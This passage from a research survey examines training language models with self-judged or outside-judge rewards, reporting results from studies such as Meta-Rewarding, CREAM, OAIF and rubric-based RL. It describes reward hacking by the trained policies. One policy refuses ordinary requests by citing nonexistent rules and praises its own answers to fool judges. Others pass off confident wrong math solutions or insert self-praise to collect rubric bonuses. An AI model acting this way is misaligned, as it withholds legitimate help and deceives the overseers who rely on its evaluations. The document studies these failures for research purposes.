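| Self-rewarding with length rule | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
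| Meta-Rewarding | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.92% before retraining. Average response length stayed close to 2,000 characters with both methods, so the gains don't come from longer answers. The baseline nearly stopped improving in the fourth round. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. The two methods were therefore indistinguishable after three rounds, but Meta-Rewarding led by four points after the fourth. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions that GPT-4 also scores, Meta-Rewarding ended at 29.1% and the baseline at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

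Training the judge caused problems almost immediately. The meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, after a single round of training. When two judgments gave the same score, it picked the one shown first 88% of the time, up from 48%. Training on these choices led the judge to give higher scores. When Wu and colleagues had successive judges score responses from the same model, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mean rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. The judge also started giving scores such as 4.75, despite instructions to use whole numbers.

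The meta-judge's preference for high scores reinforces itself. It picks judgments that give higher scores, DPO trains the model to give such scores more often, and the updated model becomes the next meta-judge. A uniform rise in scores would do no harm, because DPO uses only the order of the responses, but scores on a five-point scale can't rise far. Wu and colleagues report that scores approached the maximum and the judge became less able to tell responses apart. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used only response pairs in rounds three and four.

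It is also unclear how much the extra training improved the judge. One test had each judge pick the best and worst of seven responses and counted how often GPT-4 agreed. After two rounds, agreement (leaving out ties) was 72% for Meta-Rewarding and 60% for the baseline, but by the fourth round it was 79% and 78%. In a second test, GPT-4 labeled 170 ordinary pairs of responses in advance. The final judges agreed with it on 57% and 53% of them, with a standard error of about four points, which is barely better than chance. They did better at picking the best and worst of seven responses when each response had 11 scores, and those are the pairs the loop trains on. Agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the gain didn't last into later rounds. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's responses had drifted too far from the human-written ones in the test.

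### CREAM: softer labels for close calls

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the labels. A model judging its own outputs must pick one response as better even when both are equally good, and DPO treats that label as certain. The policy then learns a false distinction, and later training rounds build on that error.

Outside the loop, one could show a pair to several reward models and distrust the label if they disagreed. CREAM uses the model's own previous version as the second opinion. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and the current and previous models both rank them. Five responses form ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, their Kendall correlation is $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$, and the consistency rate is $C = (\tau+1)/2 = 0.8$. CREAM averages $C$ over all prompts and uses it to weight two copies of the DPO loss:

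$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(y_l, y_w)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the current model ranks first and $y_l$ the one it ranks last. The second copy swaps the labels.

Wang and colleagues derive this form from a penalty on overconfidence. Write $p$ for the probability, under the policy in training, that $y_w$ beats $y_l$. The DPO loss is $-\log p$. Their penalty is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is smallest when $p$ is one half. Adding it with weight $\lambda$ gives

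$$-\log p + \lambda\big[-\log p - \log(1-p)\big] = (1+2\lambda)\big[-C\log p - (1-C)\log(1-p)\big], \qquad C = \frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}$$

Up to a constant factor, the penalized loss is therefore DPO with a soft label that gives $y_w$ probability $C$ of being the winner. $C$ is 1 with no penalty, two thirds with a penalty weight of 1, and approaches one half as the weight grows. The loss is smallest at $p = C$, so the policy stops widening the gap once its preference for $y_w$ reaches $C$.

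The derivation covers only values of $C$ above one half, but the measured rate can be lower. In CREAM's first round it averaged 0.39, and at that value the loss is smallest when the policy slightly prefers the response it ranked last. The low rate may be partly due to the first round comparing two different kinds of score. The method normally scores a response by how much its log-probability has risen since the initial model. In the first round, the previous model is the initial model, so its score would always be zero, and CREAM uses its plain log-probability instead. In later rounds, the rate averaged between 0.81 and 0.92.

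The experiments also differ from those of Yuan and colleagues in this scoring rule. Wang and colleagues found that models with about 7 billion parameters judge poorly when prompted, and a version of the loop that used prompted judging lost accuracy from its first round. They therefore used the log-probability rule for both CREAM and the plain self-rewarding baseline. The rule gives higher scores to responses that earlier training has already made more likely, so each round tends to push the model further in the same direction as the last.

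The tests were five sets of questions with known answers, covering science, commonsense reasoning and grade-school math. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Round 0 is the model after supervised training on human data.

| Self-labeled rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, plain self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
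| Llama-2, plain self-rewarding | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 | – | – | – |

With Llama-3, plain self-rewarding gained less than a point in the first round but ended almost 12 points below its starting accuracy. With the weaker Llama-2, it lost accuracy from the start. A run that stopped after two rounds, like the original experiment, would have ended before most of Llama-3's decline. CREAM peaked in the third round and then lost about a point, so the regularizer mostly prevented the decline without producing steady progress.

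The consistency signal misses errors that successive versions of the judge share. If a judge wavers between two equally good responses, successive versions will often disagree, and CREAM gives the label less weight. If both versions overrate answers that end with a summary, they agree, and CREAM treats their shared bias as confidence. An outside reference should help most where the model's own judgment is weak, and the results partly support this. When Wang and colleagues checked Llama-2's rankings against an external reward model rather than against Llama-2's previous version, accuracy after one round was higher on four of the five tasks. For the stronger Llama-3, the external reference helped on only two.

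### Two reward signals inside one model

A model trained with DPO can rate responses by answering a judging prompt or through the reward implied by its probabilities, as in CREAM. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in a self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B. They disagreed on 49.5% to 52.5% of each round's new response pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

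One would expect disagreement at that rate if one of the signals were no better than chance, and the prompted judge is more likely to be that signal. On RewardBench, a public test in which the better answer of each pair is known, it was right about 50% of the time for Mistral-7B and 60% for the instruction-tuned version. When the two signals agreed, their shared verdict was more accurate than either alone.

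SCIR, a method from Zhou and colleagues, adds a loss that pushes the two signals toward the same confident judgment and trains the policy only on pairs where they agree. It also averages over several judging prompts and penalizes length. Over three rounds on Mistral-7B, SCIR raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, while plain self-rewarding made a small gain and then fell back to its starting level of 10.7%.

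Their baseline was three rounds of plain self-rewarding on the instruction-tuned model. The ordinary AlpacaEval win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, a larger gain than Yuan and colleagues reported, but almost all of the gain disappeared when the benchmark adjusted for length. Average response length nearly doubled, from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%.

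### When the pairs stop differing

Self-judged training can also stall because the preferred and rejected responses become too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a plain self-rewarding loop on Llama-3.1-8B and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score both kinds of response. The gap between the scores shrank by a factor of nine over the run, and the model's internal representations of the two kinds grew more alike.

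The DPO gradient explains why this matters. For one pair it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward gap that the policy already assigns to the pair. The last factor is the difference between the directions that make each response more likely. As the responses become more alike, the two directions converge and the gradient shrinks toward zero, whether the label is right or wrong. Close pairs are also the ones a judge is most likely to label wrongly, so the remaining signal becomes noisier as it weakens.

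"Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models" builds preference pairs from responses produced at different points in training. Rejected responses may come from the initial model, whose answers don't improve as the loop continues. A preliminary DPO step produces a temporary "future" model, and its best response replaces the preferred one if the current model scores it higher. The extra step means that two rounds take about as much computation as four ordinary ones. With that amount of computation, Llama-3.1-8B reached a 29.44% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.69% for plain self-rewarding.

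The method keeps the two responses in each pair different, but it does not make the judge more accurate. The current model still picks the winners, and comparing newer responses with the initial model's may reward any habit the policy has acquired during training.

### Who scored the gains

Most of the reported improvements were judged by models in the GPT-4 family. According to Zhou and colleagues, the judge on AlpacaEval 2 is the 1106 preview version of GPT-4. Wu and colleagues used the same model as the standard for testing whether their self-judge had improved. A GPT-4 preference unrelated to quality could therefore raise both the responses' scores and the self-judge's measured accuracy. The length-controlled score corrects for a preference for longer responses, but not for other preferences that two language models might share, such as for headings or a confident tone.

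Yuan and colleagues also used an outside model to decide when to stop training. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compare responses from successive checkpoints. The policy produced its own preference labels, but without Claude 2's comparisons, training might have continued past the policy's best version.

Plain self-judging looks weaker on tests with answer keys. Yuan and colleagues' model lost accuracy on GSM8k as its win rate rose, and Zhou and colleagues' baseline gained less than half a point on the same test. Most of the training prompts in both experiments were general instructions, so these math scores don't rule out better answers to such prompts. The CREAM experiments are a closer test because their training prompts included questions from the same five tasks used for evaluation, and the plain loop ended well below where it started. Modified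 loops did better. CREAM gained about three points at its peak, and Temporal Self-Rewarding beat the best plain version by 2.66 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

These experiments all date from 2024 and 2025, and the longest run described here had five self-labeled rounds. Two or three rounds may be too few to show the compounding drift discussed in the previous section.

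Yuan and colleagues also checked their results with people. For each of 50 prompts, three annotators compared the supervised baseline's answer with each later version's answer without knowing which model wrote which, and the majority decided. Later versions beat the baseline by wider margins, which matched GPT-4's ranking. The annotators were the researchers themselves. With 50 prompts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about seven points, so the check could confirm a large improvement over the baseline but could not precisely measure the gain from one round to the next.

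## Experiments with a fixed outside judge

A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout retraining, unlike a self-judge, and can be much larger than the policy it scores. Much of the research since 2024 is about how quickly a policy learns to exploit such a judge's fixed mistakes and how much a better judge helps.

### Online AI feedback

The earliest result was favorable. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, shrank the refresh round to a single training step. Their method, online AI feedback (OAIF), samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy, has a frozen judge pick the better one, and makes one DPO update before sampling again. The judge compares each pair in both orders and the method averages the scores, which cancels any habit of favoring the response in first position. The survey *Preference Tuning with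 Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes out the objective, which amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{OAIF} = \mathbb{E}_{(y_w, y_l) \sim \pi_{\theta^-}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(y_w, y_l)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\theta^-}$ is the current policy with its weights treated as constants, so the update does not account for how new weights also change which responses are compared.

The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small model from Google, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The tasks were summarizing posts and answering prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Guo and colleagues compared OAIF with ordinary offline DPO, which trained on pairs that people had labeled in advance. On summaries, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator, offline DPO's win rate over the starting model fell sharply from about step 3,500, while OAIF's win rate kept rising and passed it after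 step 4,000.

Human raters agreed that OAIF was better. They preferred its summaries to offline DPO's in 63.7% of comparisons and offline DPO's in 7.7%, and the rest were ties. They also preferred OAIF by 58.6% to 20.2% on helpfulness and by 60.3% to 3.8% on harmlessness.

OAIF had both fresher responses and a different labeler in this comparison. Guo and colleagues also repeated the summary experiment with smaller judges, which helps to separate the effects of these two differences. The table gives OAIF's win rate in percent against four other models, again as judged by Gemini Pro. RLAIF here means reinforcement learning against a reward model that was trained on PaLM 2-L's labels and then kept fixed.

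| Judge in OAIF | Starting model | Offline DPO, human labels | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the policy) | 82 | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| PaLM 2-S | 87 | 47 | 52 | 64 |
| PaLM 2-L | 95 | 82 | 82 | 87 |

Training on fresh responses labeled by a judge no larger than the policy did not beat training on old responses with human labels. OAIF had a large advantage over offline DPO only with the large judge. In the terms of the first section, OAIF supplied coverage in every row, and the size of the gain depended on how correct the labels were.

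The range of responses a reward model was trained on still seems to have mattered. In another run, Guo and colleagues kept sampling from the current policy but took the labels from RLAIF's fixed reward model instead of PaLM 2-L. That version won fewer than 30% of comparisons with OAIF. They attribute the gap to the reward model's difficulty with responses unlike those it was trained on. A reward model is also less precise than the judge it imitates, so the shift in responses may not be the whole cause.

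OAIF's responses were also much longer than those of the other methods. When Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, people still rated OAIF's higher, so length doesn't explain the whole gain. The policy also followed the judge closely. When the researchers told the judge to prefer helpful and very short responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human quality ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the starting model's 3.19. An unstated preference in the judge would presumably affect the policy in the same way.

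Guo and colleagues showed people the best checkpoints, which they had selected by reading outputs and by Gemini Pro's win rates, so the human ratings can't show whether quality would have fallen later in training. Later work in the same line mostly refined the judge's signal. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the judge's binary choice with a numerical score and reported better results than OAIF, with GPT-4-Turbo among the evaluators.

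### Judges that reason, and a gold labeler that failed

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran training well past the point where a judge stops being useful. Their gold labeler was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train small Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges output a score directly, while the reasoning judges write an analysis first and were also trained on the gold labeler's written reasoning.

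Liu and colleagues then kept the judges frozen and trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against them for up to 1,200 steps. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Every step therefore used new responses from the current policy.

Nearly all the policies ended close to the maximum score from their own judge, but the gold labeler's scores for policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually fell steeply, at every judge size. With larger judges, the scores peaked higher and fell later. Penalizing distance from the starting policy did not prevent the decline. For policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold labeler's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then climbed quickly.

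The judges' accuracy beforehand did not predict this split. The table shows how closely several of the judges agreed with the gold labeler, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's late scores from the gold labeler |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold labeler | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without copying the gold labeler's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
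| 4B, reasoning, copied from the gold labeler | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, copied from the gold labeler | 89.3 | Rose |

The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that failed, and two judges with almost identical agreement produced opposite results. Part of the reason may be the responses Liu and colleagues used to measure agreement. These came from the same collection as the judges' training data and were written by other models, not by a policy that had spent hundreds of steps adapting to the judge.

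The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. An 8B judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse reward hacking (raising a score without doing the task better) than one that averaged 200. Neither did as well as the judge that averaged about 980.

Liu and colleagues read the policies' outputs and found that training had failed even though the gold labeler's scores were rising. Late in training, the policy built on Llama-3.1-8B declined ordinary requests, citing rules that did not exist, and added text endorsing its own answer. Liu and colleagues checked more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. The gold labeler gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times, including with rules aimed at this behavior.

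The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a variant trained against a judge that compares responses in pairs scored 86.2%, close to OpenAI's o3. The Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models.

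One plausible explanation is that a small judge that copies a larger model's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so a trick that fools the small judge also fools the larger model. The table fits this, since policies trained against the 8B judge without copied reasoning fooled only that judge. But it can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 was fooled too. Whatever the cause, a stronger model's score is weak evidence of quality after long training against a related judge, unless someone also reads the outputs.

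### Acceptance without accuracy

Problems with known answers avoid this difficulty, because persuasive wording cannot raise a score based on an answer key. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K math problems. A frozen judge read each problem and solution, without the correct answer, and the reward was the judge's calibrated probability that the solution was right. The experiments used eight judges from four model families in 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four runs per pairing.

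In all 11 pairings where Wang recorded the acceptance rate, the judge accepted more answers as training went on. But accuracy on 200 held-out problems, averaged over runs, never rose by more than 0.04 in any pairing, which is about the size of the sampling error. The table shows the results for the 0.5B policy, which started at an accuracy of 0.33. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. The fooled fraction is explained below.

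| Judge | AUC | Acceptance, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
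| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The answers that got through were mostly ordinary wrong solutions in confident prose. In one that the 7B Qwen judge accepted, every step was correct until the last line, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

To measure how deeply a policy exploits a judge, Wang computes

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $\text{FPR}_0$ is its value before training. If a judge accepts 22% of wrong answers at first and 54% later, $h = 0.32/0.78 \approx 0.41$. The table's last column averages $h$ between steps 101 and 150. Over the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between this average and the judge's AUC was $-0.69$, so judges with a higher AUC usually had a lower average $h$. Within each family, the larger judge also did better. Across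 families, size alone was not a good guide, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

The training recipe, rather than the judge, could have caused the flat accuracy, so Wang ran the same training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096) on 500 held-out problems, which suggests that the judge was why that policy had not improved. The 0.5B policy gained only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so the table above can't show that a perfect labeler would have helped it. The table does show that weak judges did harm, because accuracy fell far below its starting level.

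Answers sampled during training became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the 0.5B policy with the 7B Qwen judge, their accuracy rose from 23% to 47%. In the four pairings that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy giving its most likely answer more often, which is the sharpening described in the theory section. Training on the answer key had the same effect early on.

Wang also tested the common explanation that the pace of judge hacking depends on the gap in capability between judge and policy. If so, a small policy should take longer to fool a much stronger judge. The gap between the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge is larger than the gap between the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge, both by parameter count and by skill on the task, but the 0.5B policy reached a fooled fraction of one half about 3.5 times sooner. A second planned comparison went the same way. Twelve pairings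 are too few to settle the question, and Wang reports that the data cannot formally separate the judge's quality from the gap.

The experiment is also limited to one task and one prompt, the judges answered yes or no without reasoning, and no penalty kept the policies near their starting point. Wang chose some of the measures, including the late average of $h$, after seeing early results. The only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as that policy did, so the experiment did not really test a weaker judge. Wang also discloses that an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction, and that he checked the numbers.

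Wang's runs had harsher conditions than OAIF's successful ones, where the judge was far stronger than the policy and the DPO loss tied the policy to its starting point. Both sets of runs used current responses for every update. In Wang's runs, the judge kept accepting the same kind of wrong answer despite a constant supply of new samples, and training made such answers more common.

### Which blind spot a policy finds first

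A judge can have many weaknesses, and a policy doesn't exploit all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one it would find first. Their reasoning is that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. They call the product of the two rates exposure:

$$r = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

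Here $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it as a correct answer. Each training step used 256 responses, so $256\,r$ is the expected number of rewarded examples per step.

For instance, suppose a policy produces one pattern in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, giving about 6 rewarded examples per step. Another pattern fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of responses, giving about 0.7 per step. In the experiments, a pattern usually began to spread quickly after several hundred rewarded examples. If these rates stayed constant, the first pattern would reach 400 rewarded examples in about 65 steps and the second in about 580, but each run lasted only 300 steps.

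Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5B policy, seven judges that could see the correct answer, and 14 known kinds of empty response that judges sometimes mark as correct. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model matched any of these patterns, and unmodified policies did not exploit the judge within 300 steps, so they mixed the patterns into the policy's earlier fine-tuning data at different rates.

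Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based on the judge's false-positive rate alone would have been correct in 6. The researchers recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six of these, fine-tuning included only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, and predictions based on exposure were correct in all six. In the other four, a rule blocked one pattern, and they were correct in three.

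Blocking a pattern did little to protect the judge. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the previously winning pattern, the policy found another, only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Later takeovers were also harder to predict, because exposure describes the policy at the start. Once one pattern had spread, another that the judge accepted more often could replace it. A refresh loop would therefore need to measure the production rates again each round, even with a frozen judge.

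High accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from exploitation either. One judge, fine-tuned from another, was more accurate than the original on the policy's normal answers (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted some of the empty patterns far more often, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one run for the original.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. GRPO rewards a response relative to the others in its group, so an accepted answer counts for more when most of the group fails. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of eight responses, each accepted one receives an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. At the start, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20% of responses to hard problems and a little under two thirds of responses to easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7. An accepted fake answer therefore pulled the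 policy more than twice as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

The study tested only one small policy on math problems, with patterns that the researchers listed and planted themselves. A larger policy may find weaknesses that no list includes. Exposure is most useful for checking a judge against known failures before training starts.

### Rubric rewards and stronger judges

A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide, but the reward still depends on the judge's verdicts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a test environment for observing reward hacking directly. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scores each response against the rubric. A second copy of the model checks for a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout or explicit self-praise, and adds a bonus of 0.5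 if it finds it. The policy trains on the sum, and the researchers can track both parts separately.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It found features sooner when they tended to appear alongside good answers early in training, probably because training for real quality also made those features more common. The researchers suspect that in the other two combinations, the feature was so rare that the policy would have needed longer to discover it. A weakness may therefore exist even if the policy doesn't exploit it within a few hundred steps.

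Exploitation also reduced the models' skill. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, the original policy scored 42.8, compared with 47.4 after ordinary rubric training and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The damage didn't always show on general tests. One model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for its counterpart from ordinary training, and the researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge rewarded the same habits. Their reference score also comes from a language model, so it would not reveal any weakness of that judge beyond the added bonus.

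Real judges can be biased without anyone planting the bias. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. Three frontier models from different companies served as a reference panel. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel models. This share probably understates the judge's errors, because a credit counted as correct if even one panel model agreed with it.

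With the weak judge, the share of wrong new credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The judge's reward kept climbing, while the panel's score improved much less and then stalled. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. Repeating the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave the same pattern.

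With the strong judge, the share of new credits that were undeserved stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. This was a large improvement. HealthBench scores were still rising at the end.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They gave credit for criteria that a response only partly met, inferred claims that it never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. Even current judges differ widely on difficult criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a test of 18 judges on the harder half of disputed rubric items, where balanced accuracy ranged from about 56% to 85%.

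The panel is too expensive to consult throughout a real training run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to produce those responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric's criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no such warning. The measure needs no outside judge, but the evidence for it comes from only four runs.

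A better judge also could not make up for an incomplete rubric. Evaluators that used the rubric preferred the responses of the policy trained with the strong judge, but evaluators without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers*. Most of the gains came on criteria that a response meets by including something. Responses with more of these gains tended to be longer and contain more claims, and the evaluators without the rubric rated them lower for factual correctness, relevance and concision. The strong judge was mostly applying the criteria correctly, so fresher samples would have led to more long answers of the same kind.

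## Experiments in which a separate judge is retrained alongside the model

Retraining the judge alongside the policy lets developers correct the judge's mistakes as the policy starts to exploit them, but only if the new labels are correct. In the experiments below, those labels come from mathematicians, an answer checker, deliberately spoiled copies of good answers, or the judge itself.

A short calculation shows why the source matters. Like the toy model in the theory section, it does not come from a published experiment. Let $b_t$ be the amount by which the judge overrates some habit of the policy in round $t$. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the labels in each update comes from a correct outside source, that the judge supplies the rest, and that the policy's newest responses add a fresh error $d$. If the retrained judge settles at the average of its labels, then

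$$b_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,b_t + d$$

With no outside labels, the error grows by $d$ every round. With a share $\rho$ of correct outside labels, it levels off at $d/\rho$, which is $10d$ for $\rho = 0.1$ and $2d$ for $\rho = 0.5$. Even a small share of correct labels therefore stops the error from growing without limit, but only if those labels cover responses with the habit in question. Correct labels on algebra problems leave $\rho$ at zero for invented citations, unless what the judge learns from algebra carries over.

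*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea where the true answer is very expensive to get. A model predicts how much a proposed change to training would help, and its predictions are recalibrated against a small number of real training runs.

### A reward model that labels its own data

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, tested a judge with very little outside correction. They trained a reward model on 15% of a labeled preference dataset and let it label the remaining pairs itself. Each loop has four steps:

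1. The reward model reads two stored answers to each question and gives each answer a probability of being good.
2. A filter keeps the pairs in which one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45.
3. If too few pairs pass (the cutoff was about 600 on one dataset), a second filter keeps pairs whose probabilities differ by more than about 0.3. If that also finds too few, the loop ends.
4. The reward model trains on the pairs from this loop and the previous one, with the higher-scoring answer as the winner.

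A pair scored 0.58 and 0.40 passes the first filter, and a pair scored 0.92 and 0.60 passes only the second. Huang, Fan and colleagues describe the second filter as a way to find harder, more ambiguous pairs, but a gap of 0.3 means the model already clearly favors one of the two. Both filters keep the verdicts the model is confident about, so neither can remove a confident mistake.

The table gives reward model accuracy in percent, averaged over the three base models in the main results of *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B).

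| Dataset | Source of the test labels | 15% seed | After self-labeling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | People | 57.5 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Summarize | People | 59.0 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 63.5 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| StackOverflow | User votes | 67.6 | 70.0 | 69.4 |

Self-labeling worked almost as well as full labeling. It helped least on StackOverflow, where the dataset was so large that training on the 15% seed alone worked almost as well as training on the full set. Across the other three datasets, the first loop raised accuracy most, by 4.5 points on average. The second loop added little and lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy on UltraFeedback. Accuracy rose again in the third loop, when the researchers switched to the second filter.

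The convergence proof offers less support than the table. It assumes that the model is right on more than half of the pairs it is confident about, and also that training on those pairs improves accuracy. The second assumption does not follow from the first. A model with 70% overall accuracy could be right on only 55% of the pairs it selects, and training would then teach it many wrong labels.

The larger limitation is that the loop did not include the policy. The reward model labeled stored answers, and the researchers trained a policy with PPO only after the reward model was finished. They say that a stronger policy could in theory supply better responses for further labeling, but they did not try this because PPO took too much compute. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the resulting policies beat the supervised baseline on HH-RLHF and did about as well as policies whose reward models were trained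 on fully labeled data. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can extend a small set of human labels to more data of the same kind, but it does not test whether the reward model stays accurate once a policy has trained against it.

### Pairs whose quality is known in advance

A developer can also get correct labels by making one answer worse on purpose. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (ICLR 2026) uses this idea for vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images. The method generates responses at several intended quality levels. The judge compares them and writes out its reasoning, and the method discards every judgment that contradicts the intended order. The judge trains on the remaining judgments, and the cycle repeats.

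The signal is stronger than the judge's own confidence because it exists before the judge gives a verdict. If a correct caption mentions three dogs and a spoiled copy mentions four, the judge may prefer the copy, but that judgment will never enter its training data. The method raised the overall accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter Llama judge from 0.38 to 0.51 on VL-RewardBench, a public test of such judges. The judge was still wrong about half the time, but it often beat much larger models, including GPT-4o.

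This experiment also trained only a judge, so it did not test the suggestion that a judge could keep pace with improving models. The judge learns from these pairs about the flaws their designers thought to introduce, but a policy may develop other flaws as it is optimized.

### Cooper: an answer checker corrects the judge at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the judge during reinforcement learning and compared it with a frozen copy of the same judge. The judge, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a math problem, the reference answer and a response, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

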